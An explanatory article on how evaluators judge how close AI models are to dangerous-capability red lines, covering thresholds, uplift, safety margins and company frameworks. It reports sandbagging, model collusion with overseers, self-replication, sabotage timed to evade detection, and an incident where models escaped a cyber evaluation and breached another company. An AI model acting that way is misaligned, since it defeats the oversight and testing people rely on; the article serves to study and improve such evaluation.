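# Measuring how close AI systems are to dangerous-capability red lines

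## What red lines are and what it means to be close to one

In AI safety, a red line is a level of capability, behaviour or risk that some group has agreed or declared to be unacceptable, either outright or without stated safeguards. Scientists, governments and the companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier models) have proposed red lines for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, software that copies itself and a few other dangers. Evaluators give a model tasks and try to judge from the results how close it is to a red line. This is hard because the results are rarely in the same units as the line. For example, a line may concern mass casualties when the test result is a percentage on an exam.

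### The vocabulary

A yellow line is an early-warning level set before a red line, and crossing it triggers closer testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide what safeguards a model needs. The framework's High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement work as a yellow and a red line, though it doesn't use those terms. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI wants to make significant progress on security and safety research by the time a model reaches High, so that the work is finished before a model reaches Critical.

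A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would make a specified serious harm significantly easier. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls such abilities tripwires and uses them in if-then commitments. The developer commits that if a model has capability X, it will put protections Y in place or delay the model. Karnofsky's standard example is a model that can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction.

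A risk threshold is the greatest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. An invented example is "no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that this model contributes to an event killing 10,000 people". Writers on the subject often state the size of the harm but tend to leave out the probability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, define a catastrophe as 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, though they admit that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a number, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls the lack of agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable a persistent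 problem.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, while a risk threshold is defined by how much risk the model poses in the world. A model with good enough safeguards around it can therefore cross a capability threshold and stay below the risk threshold.

A model's capability is different from its propensity. Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it. For example, if testers instruct a model to copy its own files to a second computer and start itself up there, and it succeeds, it has that capability. Propensity is how often the model does something unprompted, such as how many times it begins to copy itself over ten thousand ordinary coding sessions in which nobody asks it to. A model may be able to copy itself but never do so unprompted.

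Uplift is how much a model raises someone's chance, speed or scale of success over what other tools allow. If 10 of 100 novices complete a difficult but harmless laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 40 of 100 complete it with the model's help, the uplift is 30 percentage points. The result depends on which tools the comparison group has. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That baseline predates ChatGPT, so help from a new model still counts as uplift even if last year's models already gave the same help. An early Anthropic policy, which Karnofsky quotes, used "today's baseline" of search engines and textbooks, which leaves open whether the baseline moves as other AI tools spread.

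### Where the lines came from

AI developers were the first to write thresholds down. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with the first version of its framework that December, as Alaga and colleagues record. In these early documents, the companies gave little reasoning for where they set the thresholds. Karnofsky thought this was excusable because companies that waited for thorough research might wait for years while the models improved.

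The phrase "red lines" gained its present currency partly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, a series of meetings that brings together senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing in March of that year, proposes five:

- No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly approved the step and helped with it.
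- No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

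The deception line differs from the others because a model that crosses it makes measurements for the rest unreliable. The signatories also say it is up to developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

At the AI Seoul Summit two months later, 16 developers promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces current company frameworks to that promise and to a ministerial statement that 27 nations and the European Union signed there. It also finds that the resulting thresholds are largely qualitative, capability-based, or both.

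The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, began in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have now signed it, urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers report that the same six domains came up at all their workshops: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

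Diplomacy has moved more slowly than the deadline requires. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still calling for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*).

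For now, the red lines with the most operational detail are the ones companies set for themselves and can revise, as some have begun to do. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to rewrite its framework too, because the company thinks the document, which dates mostly from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building.

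Campaigners and companies define red lines somewhat differently. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines one as a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Company lines are mostly conditional. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability as opening unprecedented ones. OpenAI may release a High model once it judges the safeguards sufficient, while a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Because a developer can cross a conditional line and continue, somebody has to judge the safeguards as well as the model, whereas an absolute line only requires judging where the model stands.

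### Outcomes, behaviour and capability

People draw red lines on at least three things. "No AI-caused mass casualties" is a line on an outcome, "no copying itself without permission" is a line on behaviour, and "must not be able to take a novice through making a weapon" is a line on capability. Nearly everyone can agree on the outcome line, but nobody can test it directly, because whether people die depends on who gets hold of the model, what else they have, how good the police and hospitals are, and luck. An evaluator can estimate the chance of the outcome using a threat model (a step-by-step account of how a particular actor could cause a particular harm), but can observe the outcome only once the harm has happened.

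Evaluators can test both capability and behaviour directly, but in different ways. A single success shows that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. To test behaviour, evaluators count how often the model does something. If a model never copies itself in 300 representative runs, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it does so in no more than about 1% of runs, because a model with a 1% rate would get through 300 runs without copying itself about one time in twenty. A 1% bound is a weak guarantee for a model that runs millions of times a day, and no finite test can establish that a model will never copy itself.

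Actual lists mix these types. In the Beijing statement, the line on power-seeking concerns what a system does, while the line on self-copying concerns what it can do. The cyberattack line concerns an ability but also includes an outcome, "serious financial losses", which testers working on an isolated network cannot observe and have to estimate. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* divides its examples into AI uses and AI behaviours, and it counts capabilities as behaviours. Its ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI is a line on use that binds governments, so no test of a model could show how close a government is to breaking it.

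Lawmakers can draw a red line at a capability, a use or an outcome, and their choice determines when enforcement can begin. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a regulator can test a capability before release, but can act on uses and outcomes only after misconduct or harm. The study finds that the twenty jurisdictions mostly regulate use, while the international debate is mostly about capability.

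Making red lines testable has drawbacks. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed about red lines for AI systems that do AI research autonomously disagreed over whether such lines would work. One participant held that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it captures the abstract risk that motivated it. "Autonomous self-improvement", for example, describes the worry but is hard to measure, since it is unclear whether a program that optimises other programs already counts. Any particular benchmark score is easy to measure but may have little to do with the worry. Another participant feared that lines drawn too early could hinder beneficial work. Both objections seem right, but returning to outcome lines alone would give no warning. The objections are instead reasons to state openly the argument linking the test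 to the harm, so that others can challenge it.

### Four ways of being close

"Close to a red line" can mean a small gap in test score, a small number of missing steps on the path to harm, a short time until crossing, or a high probability that the model has crossed already. A hypothetical model, M, shows how much these can differ. The red line is that no model may be able to guide a novice through making a certain weapon, a process that evaluators have divided into eight steps.

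They also have a written exam on the subject, and have decided to treat a score of 80% as a sign that the line may be near. M scores 78%, two points below that mark.

Score gaps are easy to compute once someone has put a number on the red line, but often nobody has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 25% on whether its thresholds at the time were quantitative for every risk, and noted that even the most precise one, for AI research, came with no account of how Anthropic would measure it. Scores can also be hard to interpret because, as Karnofsky observed in 2024, most tests were far easier than the harmful task itself. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the line, but passing doesn't show how close it is or whether it has already crossed. Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could practicably run, such as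 having the model coach an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon of concern. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but evaluators would have no practical way left to show that.

In safe stand-in tasks, M reliably guides novices through five of the eight steps. The three missing steps look like a more comfortable margin than two exam points. The step count is closer to the harm than the exam is, because a novice who cannot complete every step cannot cause the harm. But the margin still depends on how finely the evaluators divide the process, and it assumes that the novice cannot get the missing help elsewhere.

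To estimate the time until crossing, evaluators need a trend, and M's developer has two. Exam scores have risen by one point a month, so M's successors should reach 80% in two months. The number of steps that the developer's models can manage has risen by one every eight months, so the remaining three should take two years. Both are straight-line forecasts for the same series of models, but the second puts the crossing twelve times as far away.

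The probability that M is already over the line depends on how well the evaluators have tested it. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out a model's best performance, and M's evaluators had only two weeks for it. Based on past cases, they estimate a 50% chance, for each of the three steps M failed, that M could complete it with better elicitation. If the three chances are independent, the probability that M can do all eight steps is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. If all three steps depend on a single skill, so that M can do either all of them or none, the probability is 50%. The two figures differ only in what they assume about why M failed, and the test results are consistent with both assumptions.

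M is two points from the red line, or three steps, or between two months and two years, and the chance that it has already crossed is between one in eight and one in two. These answers do not strictly contradict each other, because they answer different questions. But the time and the probability constrain each other. Let *T* be the time until crossing, with *T* = 0 for a model that has already crossed, and let *p* be the probability that it has. Then P(*T* = 0) = *p*, so any forecast consistent with these estimates must assign at least 12.5% probability to *T* = 0. Someone who reports only "two years" has assumed that *p* is zero.

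When deciding whether to release M next week, *p* matters most. *T* matters more to a company that needs eighteen months to secure its computers against theft, and researchers can use the list of missing steps to decide what to test next. The score gap is the easiest of the four to publish, but it is useful mainly as an input to the other three.

The probability can also change without any change to the model. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI's view of its Astra model went from "might reach" the Critical level for cybersecurity to "meets" it after further evaluations. Some signs that a model has crossed a red line can be confirmed only months later. For example, one of OpenAI's two signs of Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

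### One model or many

M was a single model, and nearly every published threshold also applies to a single model. But developers increasingly use models as AI agents. An AI agent is a model that has access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, share resources or act on each other's outputs. The agents may be copies of one model or come from rival companies.

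OpenAI defines its thresholds by what "the model" can do or enable. Its framework comes nearest to covering interaction between models in Undermining Safeguards, a category OpenAI is still researching, which includes a model colluding with the models that oversee it. The High level for self-improvement assumes an assistant for every researcher, and so many copies at once, but it concerns the help they give researchers, not how they affect each other. The Beijing statement uses the term "AI system" and the Seoul commitments use "a model or system". A generous reading of either phrase could include a group of models.

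The wording matters because models' capabilities can be combined. Suppose another company's model can do only the three steps that M fails. Evaluators who test each model alone will correctly record both as below the line, but a user who runs the two as agents, passing work between them, can complete all eight steps.

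## From a feared outcome to a threshold that can be tested

In the example of M, the eight steps and the 80% mark were given. Real evaluators have to work both out from the harm they fear, and people can reasonably disagree with any choice the evaluators make. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) go through these choices for a cyberattack in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* Their company, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), tests AI models for security risks.

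### The chain, link by link

In one example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The feared harm is an attack on critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure in one jurisdiction, which reduces what needs to be tested. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to design a test for attacks on them.

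The next choice is the actor. Gekker and colleagues choose software developers who work at the infrastructure and have no background in cybersecurity. These insiders can already write code and know something about the network, so a model that helped with either would add little. Other actors would need different help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that company thresholds for cyber mostly concern AI systems that could carry out whole attacks alone and non-experts who could use a model to mount sophisticated attacks. The companies generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, although the report acknowledges that these groups may be able to do the most harm.

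Evaluators then describe the path from the actor to the harm. In cybersecurity, they can use a model that defenders use, the Cyberattack Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. It divides an attack into seven stages: researching the target, preparing the tools, delivering them, exploiting a weakness, installing a foothold, controlling it from outside, and carrying out the attacker's aim.

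Most of these stages won't stop a given attacker, so evaluators look for the ones that do. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind call these stages bottlenecks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked out seven representative kinds of attack. To find the bottlenecks in each, they used records of real breaches and asked experts to compare the resources an attacker needs for each stage. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and depend on context.

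For the insider developer, Gekker and colleagues choose one obstacle, moving from a machine the developer can already use to more important ones on the same network. The ability to write code that spreads through the network and still works when it arrives would remove this obstacle. The task is to do this against the security products that local infrastructure operators use. They set the threshold at success in 10% of attempts, where success includes causing damage.

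A vague worry about AI and infrastructure has become a question with a yes-or-no answer, but that answer depends on every step in the reasoning from the worry to the test. For example, if the official was wrong to worry only about insiders, a model that fails this test may still help an outsider break into the network.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use a similar chain to argue that a model is safe. They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into narrower claims until a test result can support or refute each one. Alongside the claims, they list ways the argument could fail. For example, a developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly. This list helps critics see which parts of the argument to challenge, but it doesn't make the argument sound.

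### Ladders and gates

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the middle of the chain using a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder whose rungs are resources such as money, expertise, equipment and access. Nearly everyone starts with some rungs, and an AI model can add some of the missing ones.

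To put the same idea in notation, let *r*ᵢ be the ability that stage *i* of an attack requires, and *a*ᵢ the actor's ability at that stage with the model's help. The actor reaches the gate when *a*ᵢ ≥ *r*ᵢ at every stage. Any stage where *a*ᵢ falls short is a binding constraint, and a model moves the actor closer to the gate only by raising *a*ᵢ at such a stage.

The same gain in score can therefore add different amounts of danger. A benchmark might have 50 tasks on researching targets and 50 on moving through networks. Two new models could each solve 20 more tasks than their predecessor and get the same overall score, though one improved only on research and the other only on movement. Only the second model would matter for the insider developer, who knows the target but can't move through the network. A criminal gang that is good at intrusion but slow to find victims would benefit more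 from the first.

Sometimes the constraint is time or money. If an attack takes 100 days of work, including 60 to find an unknown weakness and 5 to research the target, a model that halves the time needed to find the weakness saves 30 days, while one that halves the research time saves two and a half. Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could greatly reduce the time or money needed for the stages that have historically required the most. They therefore propose scoring models by how much they reduce those requirements at the bottlenecks. Help with a stage that already takes little time or money can still matter when the harm depends on the number of victims. For example, someone who could already write one convincing scam message may gain a great deal from being able to write 100,000.

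A result in biology shows how much the use of an AI capability depends on the actor. In August 2026, as CSIS recounts, researchers used AI models to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, synthesised nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that worked. This required expert staff, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A well-equipped laboratory already has most of these, but a novice has none and so could not use the new capability.

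Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. Given the ladder picture, this shortcut seems reasonable as long as the actor stays the same, but a model too unreliable to guide a novice through seven stages might still solve the one problem on which an expert team is stuck.

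Attackers can also take different routes to the same harm. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* treats each threat model as several alternative sets of minimum capabilities, and an AI model poses the risk if it meets any one set in full. A missing ability therefore rules out only the routes that need it. The threshold can also change, since defenders may use the same model to find and repair weaknesses. CSIS wants evaluators to report this help to defenders along with the help to attackers.

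### Tripwires and limit evals

Once evaluators know which ability matters, they need a task that requires it. Karnofsky sets five conditions for his tripwires. The capability must be one that fits a plausible threat model and could emerge relatively soon. It must call for protections that are hard to put in place, since a developer can adopt easy ones immediately. Without those protections, there must be a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The description must also be specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval, his term for the hardest practicable test. Karnofsky discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president.

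Karnofsky proposes two tripwires for cyber. One is a model that could raise a moderately resourced state's hacking programme to the level of the top intelligence services. In a limit eval, people as skilled as that programme's staff would use the model to attempt difficult attacks on consenting organisations. The other tripwire is a model that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable new software vulnerabilities. To test for this, he would give the model to vulnerability researchers and see how much faster they worked. Matching a human expert would be the wrong standard, because the feared ability goes far beyond any human's.

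Tests like these are slow and expensive, so he suggests building cheaper ones out of prerequisites. The reasoning needs two premises:

1. A model with the dangerous ability would pass the limit eval.
2. A model that could pass the limit eval would pass the cheap test.

If both hold, a model that fails the simpler test lacks the dangerous ability. For example, a model that cannot spot a weakness in a short program presumably cannot run a campaign that depends on finding weaknesses in large ones. Passing proves much less, because the model may have this prerequisite but lack others.

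The second premise fails when the supposed prerequisite isn't actually required. Gekker and colleagues point out that evaluators often cut their tests off from the internet for safety, while real attackers are online. A model may therefore fail the prerequisite test only because it could not look something up. The person using the model may also supply what it lacks, as an expert would. The first premise fails if the limit eval is harder in some respect than the real task, or if its participants try less hard than people determined to cause harm.

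Even if both premises are true, the failure may be misleading, because the evaluators may have prompted the model badly or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues for this kind of reason that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Evaluators can probably get more out of a model than an amateur could, since they may be able to retrain it or use a version without safety training, but they might not match a state. A failed test is therefore better evidence about what amateurs could do with the model than about what intelligence services could do.

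A model's failure on the cheap test is more reassuring if dangerous models would rarely fail it. Suppose evaluators initially think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and 70% of harmless models fail the test. If only 5% of dangerous models would fail, a failure lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2%. If bad prompting or missing tools would make 40% of dangerous models fail, the chance falls only to 12.5%.

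A more basic difficulty is that models now pass many of the tests that are easy to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that frontier models beat expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. Once a model passes, evaluators can no longer use failure as evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability, and they need a test closer to the limit eval. If a model passes even that, Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the ability and act accordingly.

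### The score that counts as crossing

The simplest threshold is an absolute score, like the 80% mark on M's exam, but evaluators may struggle to justify the number. In an OpenAI study of biological risk, researchers treated an expert's mark of at least 8 out of 10 for a written answer as a sign of increased concern. According to the blog post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), they noted that they had chosen the number fairly arbitrarily.

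Evaluators can instead compare the model's results with those of a human group. Goemans and colleagues set the threshold at the point where a non-expert with the model performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. To find that point, evaluators should ideally give the same tasks to real non-experts and real apprentices who have only internet search. The comparison makes the model's score easier to interpret, though study volunteers may lack an attacker's motivation.

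Comparing a model with existing tools measures uplift directly. Amazon's cyber threshold is "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools for a moderately skilled attacker. Almost all the cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum reviewed concern uplift, and several qualify it with words like "significant" or "meaningful". The Forum admits that this leaves each developer to judge how much uplift is too much. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on what a threshold means while they design the test, whatever form the threshold takes and however large a margin the developer leaves before it. Disagreements about what "significant" means are much harder to settle after the results are known.

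Evaluators usually have results from many tasks of varying difficulty, and Irregular combines them into a single capability level. It runs each task several times and plots the success rate against difficulty, which normally gives a falling curve. The capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. A low rate makes sense when an attacker can keep trying, because ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success. A higher rate is more appropriate if the first failure would alert the defenders.

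The results that Rodriguez and colleagues published in 2025 can illustrate the method. They gave 50 challenges from Pattern Labs to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken:

| Difficulty | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Easy | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Medium | 4 of 28 | 14% |
| Hard | 1 of 12 | 8% |

The model's level lies between medium and hard with a cut-off of 10%, but is only easy with a cut-off of 50%. If the model had solved one more hard challenge, its success rate on hard challenges would have risen to 17%, so the curve would never have fallen below 10% and the level would have been at least hard. Developers should therefore report the cut-off and the number of tasks along with the capability level.

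### Whether the task contains the hard part

All of this assumes that evaluators know which part of an attack is hard. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes a team at Anthropic that kept asking whether it was measuring the hard part at all. Duvenaud reports that Karnofsky thought the hard part of a large attack was waiting for the right moment to strike. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, stressed subterfuge and predicting what will look suspicious. A short coding challenge doesn't test any of these skills. The team also tried to define danger as certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering combined, but couldn't defend the combinations it chose.

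In biology, the hard part is usually thought to be tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work. A model might answer every factual question about a virus correctly and still be unable to adapt a procedure to a particular laboratory. Even if it could, it might not be able to help someone with no laboratory experience.

Two findings that CSIS cites support the objection. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with the model would have. But in the other study, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage practical task. Under a threshold based on written procedures, models would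 have seemed much closer to the gate than they did in the laboratory trial. The trial doesn't rule out a modest effect, however, and its models are now more than a year old.

Tacit knowledge may also be a weaker barrier than it sounds. A commenter on *dangerous capability tests should be harder* had learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern, and pointed out that an attacker could pay someone with laboratory experience to teach the basics. For an actor who already has that experience, basic lab skills are not the main difficulty.

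The best reply to the objection is to make participants do the whole task. The post proposes a trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months, and would have to find the procedure, buy the equipment and learn the techniques alone. Nobody needs to decide beforehand which step is hardest, because participants who cannot do that step will fail. The post suggests working backwards from this trial to cheaper versions, instead of making easy tests gradually harder.

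In cybersecurity, whole-job tests are easier to build because the work is digital, but they carry risks. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cyber evaluation, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The break-in, which nobody had planned as a test, is stronger evidence of real-world ability than any puzzle could provide. CSIS concludes that, given such containment failures, safe tests should not reproduce real conditions perfectly.

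Patience is harder still to test, because a three-month trial cannot show whether a model would wait a year. Duvenaud and his colleagues collect statistics from short interactions, use them to simulate hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year of use, and work backwards to a threshold. Suppose a model would need 200 acts of sabotage to cause serious damage, and its developer wants the chance of it finishing undetected to be at most 50%. If each act has the same independent chance *d* of detection, then (1 − *d*)²⁰⁰ must be no more than 0.5, so overseers have to catch at least 0.35% of such acts, which short tests can check. But this calculation does not account for patience, because it assumes the same *d* for every act. A model that waited until nobody was checking would face a lower *d* than the tests had measured, and might need far fewer than 200 acts.

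## Warning lines and safety margins

Once evaluators have a test that contains the hard part of an attack, and have agreed on the score at which a model becomes dangerous (the capability threshold), they set a lower alert threshold. They treat any model that reaches the alert threshold as one that may soon be dangerous or already is. If they waited for a model to reach the capability threshold before acting, they would probably be late. A developer that tests in January and April may finish another round of training between the tests, and customers may find better ways to use the model it has already released. The January score was probably too low as well, since evaluators rarely get a model's best performance.

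### The margin rule

The gap between the two thresholds is the safety margin. To work out how large it should be, let *S* be a model's score today, *e* the points that better elicitation could add, *g* the points that models gain each month, and *t* the months until the next test. A determined user might get *S* + *e* out of the model today, and just before the next test the developer's best model might reach *S* + *e* + *gt*. Evaluators want that figure to stay below the capability threshold, *C*. The alert threshold, *A*, is therefore

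*A* = *C* − *e* − *gt*

Suppose the capability threshold is 60%, better elicitation could add 10 points, models gain 4 points a month, and the next test is 3 months away. The alert threshold is then 60 − 10 − (4 × 3) = 38%. A model that scores 37% today could reach 47% with better elicitation, and its successor could reach 59% by the next test, still just below the 60% threshold.

If progress doubles to 8 points a month and the alert threshold stays at 38%, the model at 37% still triggers no alert, but its successors could pass 60% in about seven weeks, roughly halfway to the next test. To restore the margin, evaluators can lower the alert threshold to 60 − 10 − 24 = 26%, or leave it at 38% and test every six weeks. The table gives the alert threshold for other intervals.

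| Months between tests | Alert at 4 points a month | Alert at 8 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 42% |
| 3 | 38% | 26% |
| 6 | 26% | 2% |
| 12 | 2% | Below zero |

Almost any model would trigger an alert set at 2%, so a developer with that threshold is in effect treating every model as dangerous. If progress is fast enough and tests are rare enough, no alert threshold would give warning in time.

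The rule also assumes that the developer can respond at once. If safeguards take *m* months to put in place, the alert threshold has to be lowered to *C* − *e* − *g*(*t* + *m*). With progress at 4 points a month and two months of preparation, the threshold drops from 38% to 30%. If a company needs eighteen months to secure its computers against theft, the formula gives a threshold far below zero. No test result would come early enough, so the company has to start work based on a forecast.

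Another weakness is that *g* is an average. If gains are as likely to be above average as below it, models will gain more than the expected 12 points in about half of all three-month periods. Suppose gains are normally distributed with a mean of 12 points and a standard deviation of 5. They would then exceed 20 points only about 5% of the time, and an evaluator who allows for a 20-point gain would set the alert at 30%. How large a gain to allow for depends on how harmful a missed crossing would be.

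### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Gemini models. The company calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyber level, for example, when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

Before a new frontier model's first external release, Google DeepMind normally runs a full assessment against these critical levels. The assessment consists mainly of early-warning evaluations, which test specific threat scenarios to find out how close the model is to each level. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that real users are likely to give it. Each level has an alert threshold, which may combine test results with expert judgement. The alert should trigger if a model could reach the level before the next full assessment.

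Google DeepMind sets no fixed date for that assessment. It runs lighter checks on later versions of a model, and repeats the full assessment if a version has gained enough capability to undermine the case for accepting its risks. It compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the one just before it. This is a good precaution because a series of small updates could otherwise use up the margin without any single one looking important. But without a fixed interval, the framework alone doesn't give a value for *t* in the margin rule.

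Google DeepMind also does not specify the size of its margin. It places its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels and calls the gap a safety buffer, so an outsider cannot tell whether the 22-point gap in the invented example would be too large or too small. In 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Google DeepMind 10% on how often it commits to test, and objected that an earlier version of the company's framework did not describe the safety buffer. Version 3.1, from April 2026, still does not describe it.

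Google DeepMind once set a numerical buffer of at least six times effective compute, in its first framework from 2024, according to the blog post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The company planned to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning, a plan the post criticizes as only an aim. One advantage of measuring the buffer in effective compute rather than months is that faster training automatically brings the next test forward. But if the buffer and the interval between tests are both exactly sixfold, progress alone can use up the whole buffer before the next test, leaving nothing to cover poor elicitation.

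Other developers are often vague about timing as well. Nine of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, address how often to evaluate. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of twelve developers 10% or less on this point, because they didn't commit to a regular schedule. The Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

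The right size for a safety margin differs between biology and cyber and changes as tests improve, so a published margin could look more exact than it is. Publishing a separate margin for each danger and revising it openly would help. Developers can state a margin in months or in compute without revealing anything about the test questions.

After an alert, Google DeepMind examines how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and then draws up a response plan. Most plans will involve safeguards, but if the company decides that the model is still far from the level and its risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

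Raising the threshold after a model has reached it can be justified, though it looks suspicious. In the invented example, suppose a model scores 40% and sets off the alert at 38%. Evaluators then spend a month on elicitation and find that it adds 3 points rather than 10. The same rule now puts the threshold at 60 − 3 − 12 = 45%, above the model's score. The developer has corrected an estimate if it can point to the term that changed and to the evidence for the change; otherwise it has just given itself more room. Outsiders can tell which happened only if the developer publishes the terms.

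Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark harms described as significant but not severe. The tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, concerns attacks below the severe scale. These levels are easy to confuse with alert thresholds, which signal that a severe harm may be near. A model that reaches a tracked level needs its own safeguards, even if it is far from a critical level. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but notes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

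### Risk tiers in the EU Code

In Europe, regulators now have some say over these judgements. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) or, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request information, gain access to models and order recalls.

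One of the Code's principles works like a safety margin. Developers will often need to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer whose model is far below a red line can therefore rely on a simpler test, but has to test more thoroughly as its models approach the line.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how an imaginary developer might apply the Code. For each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, the developer defines tiers by what a model can do, lists the safeguards for each tier and estimates when its models may reach the higher ones. At least one tier must be beyond what its current models can do, so the developer has to decide on safeguards before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these particular tiers and that the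 draft's safeguards may not be enough.

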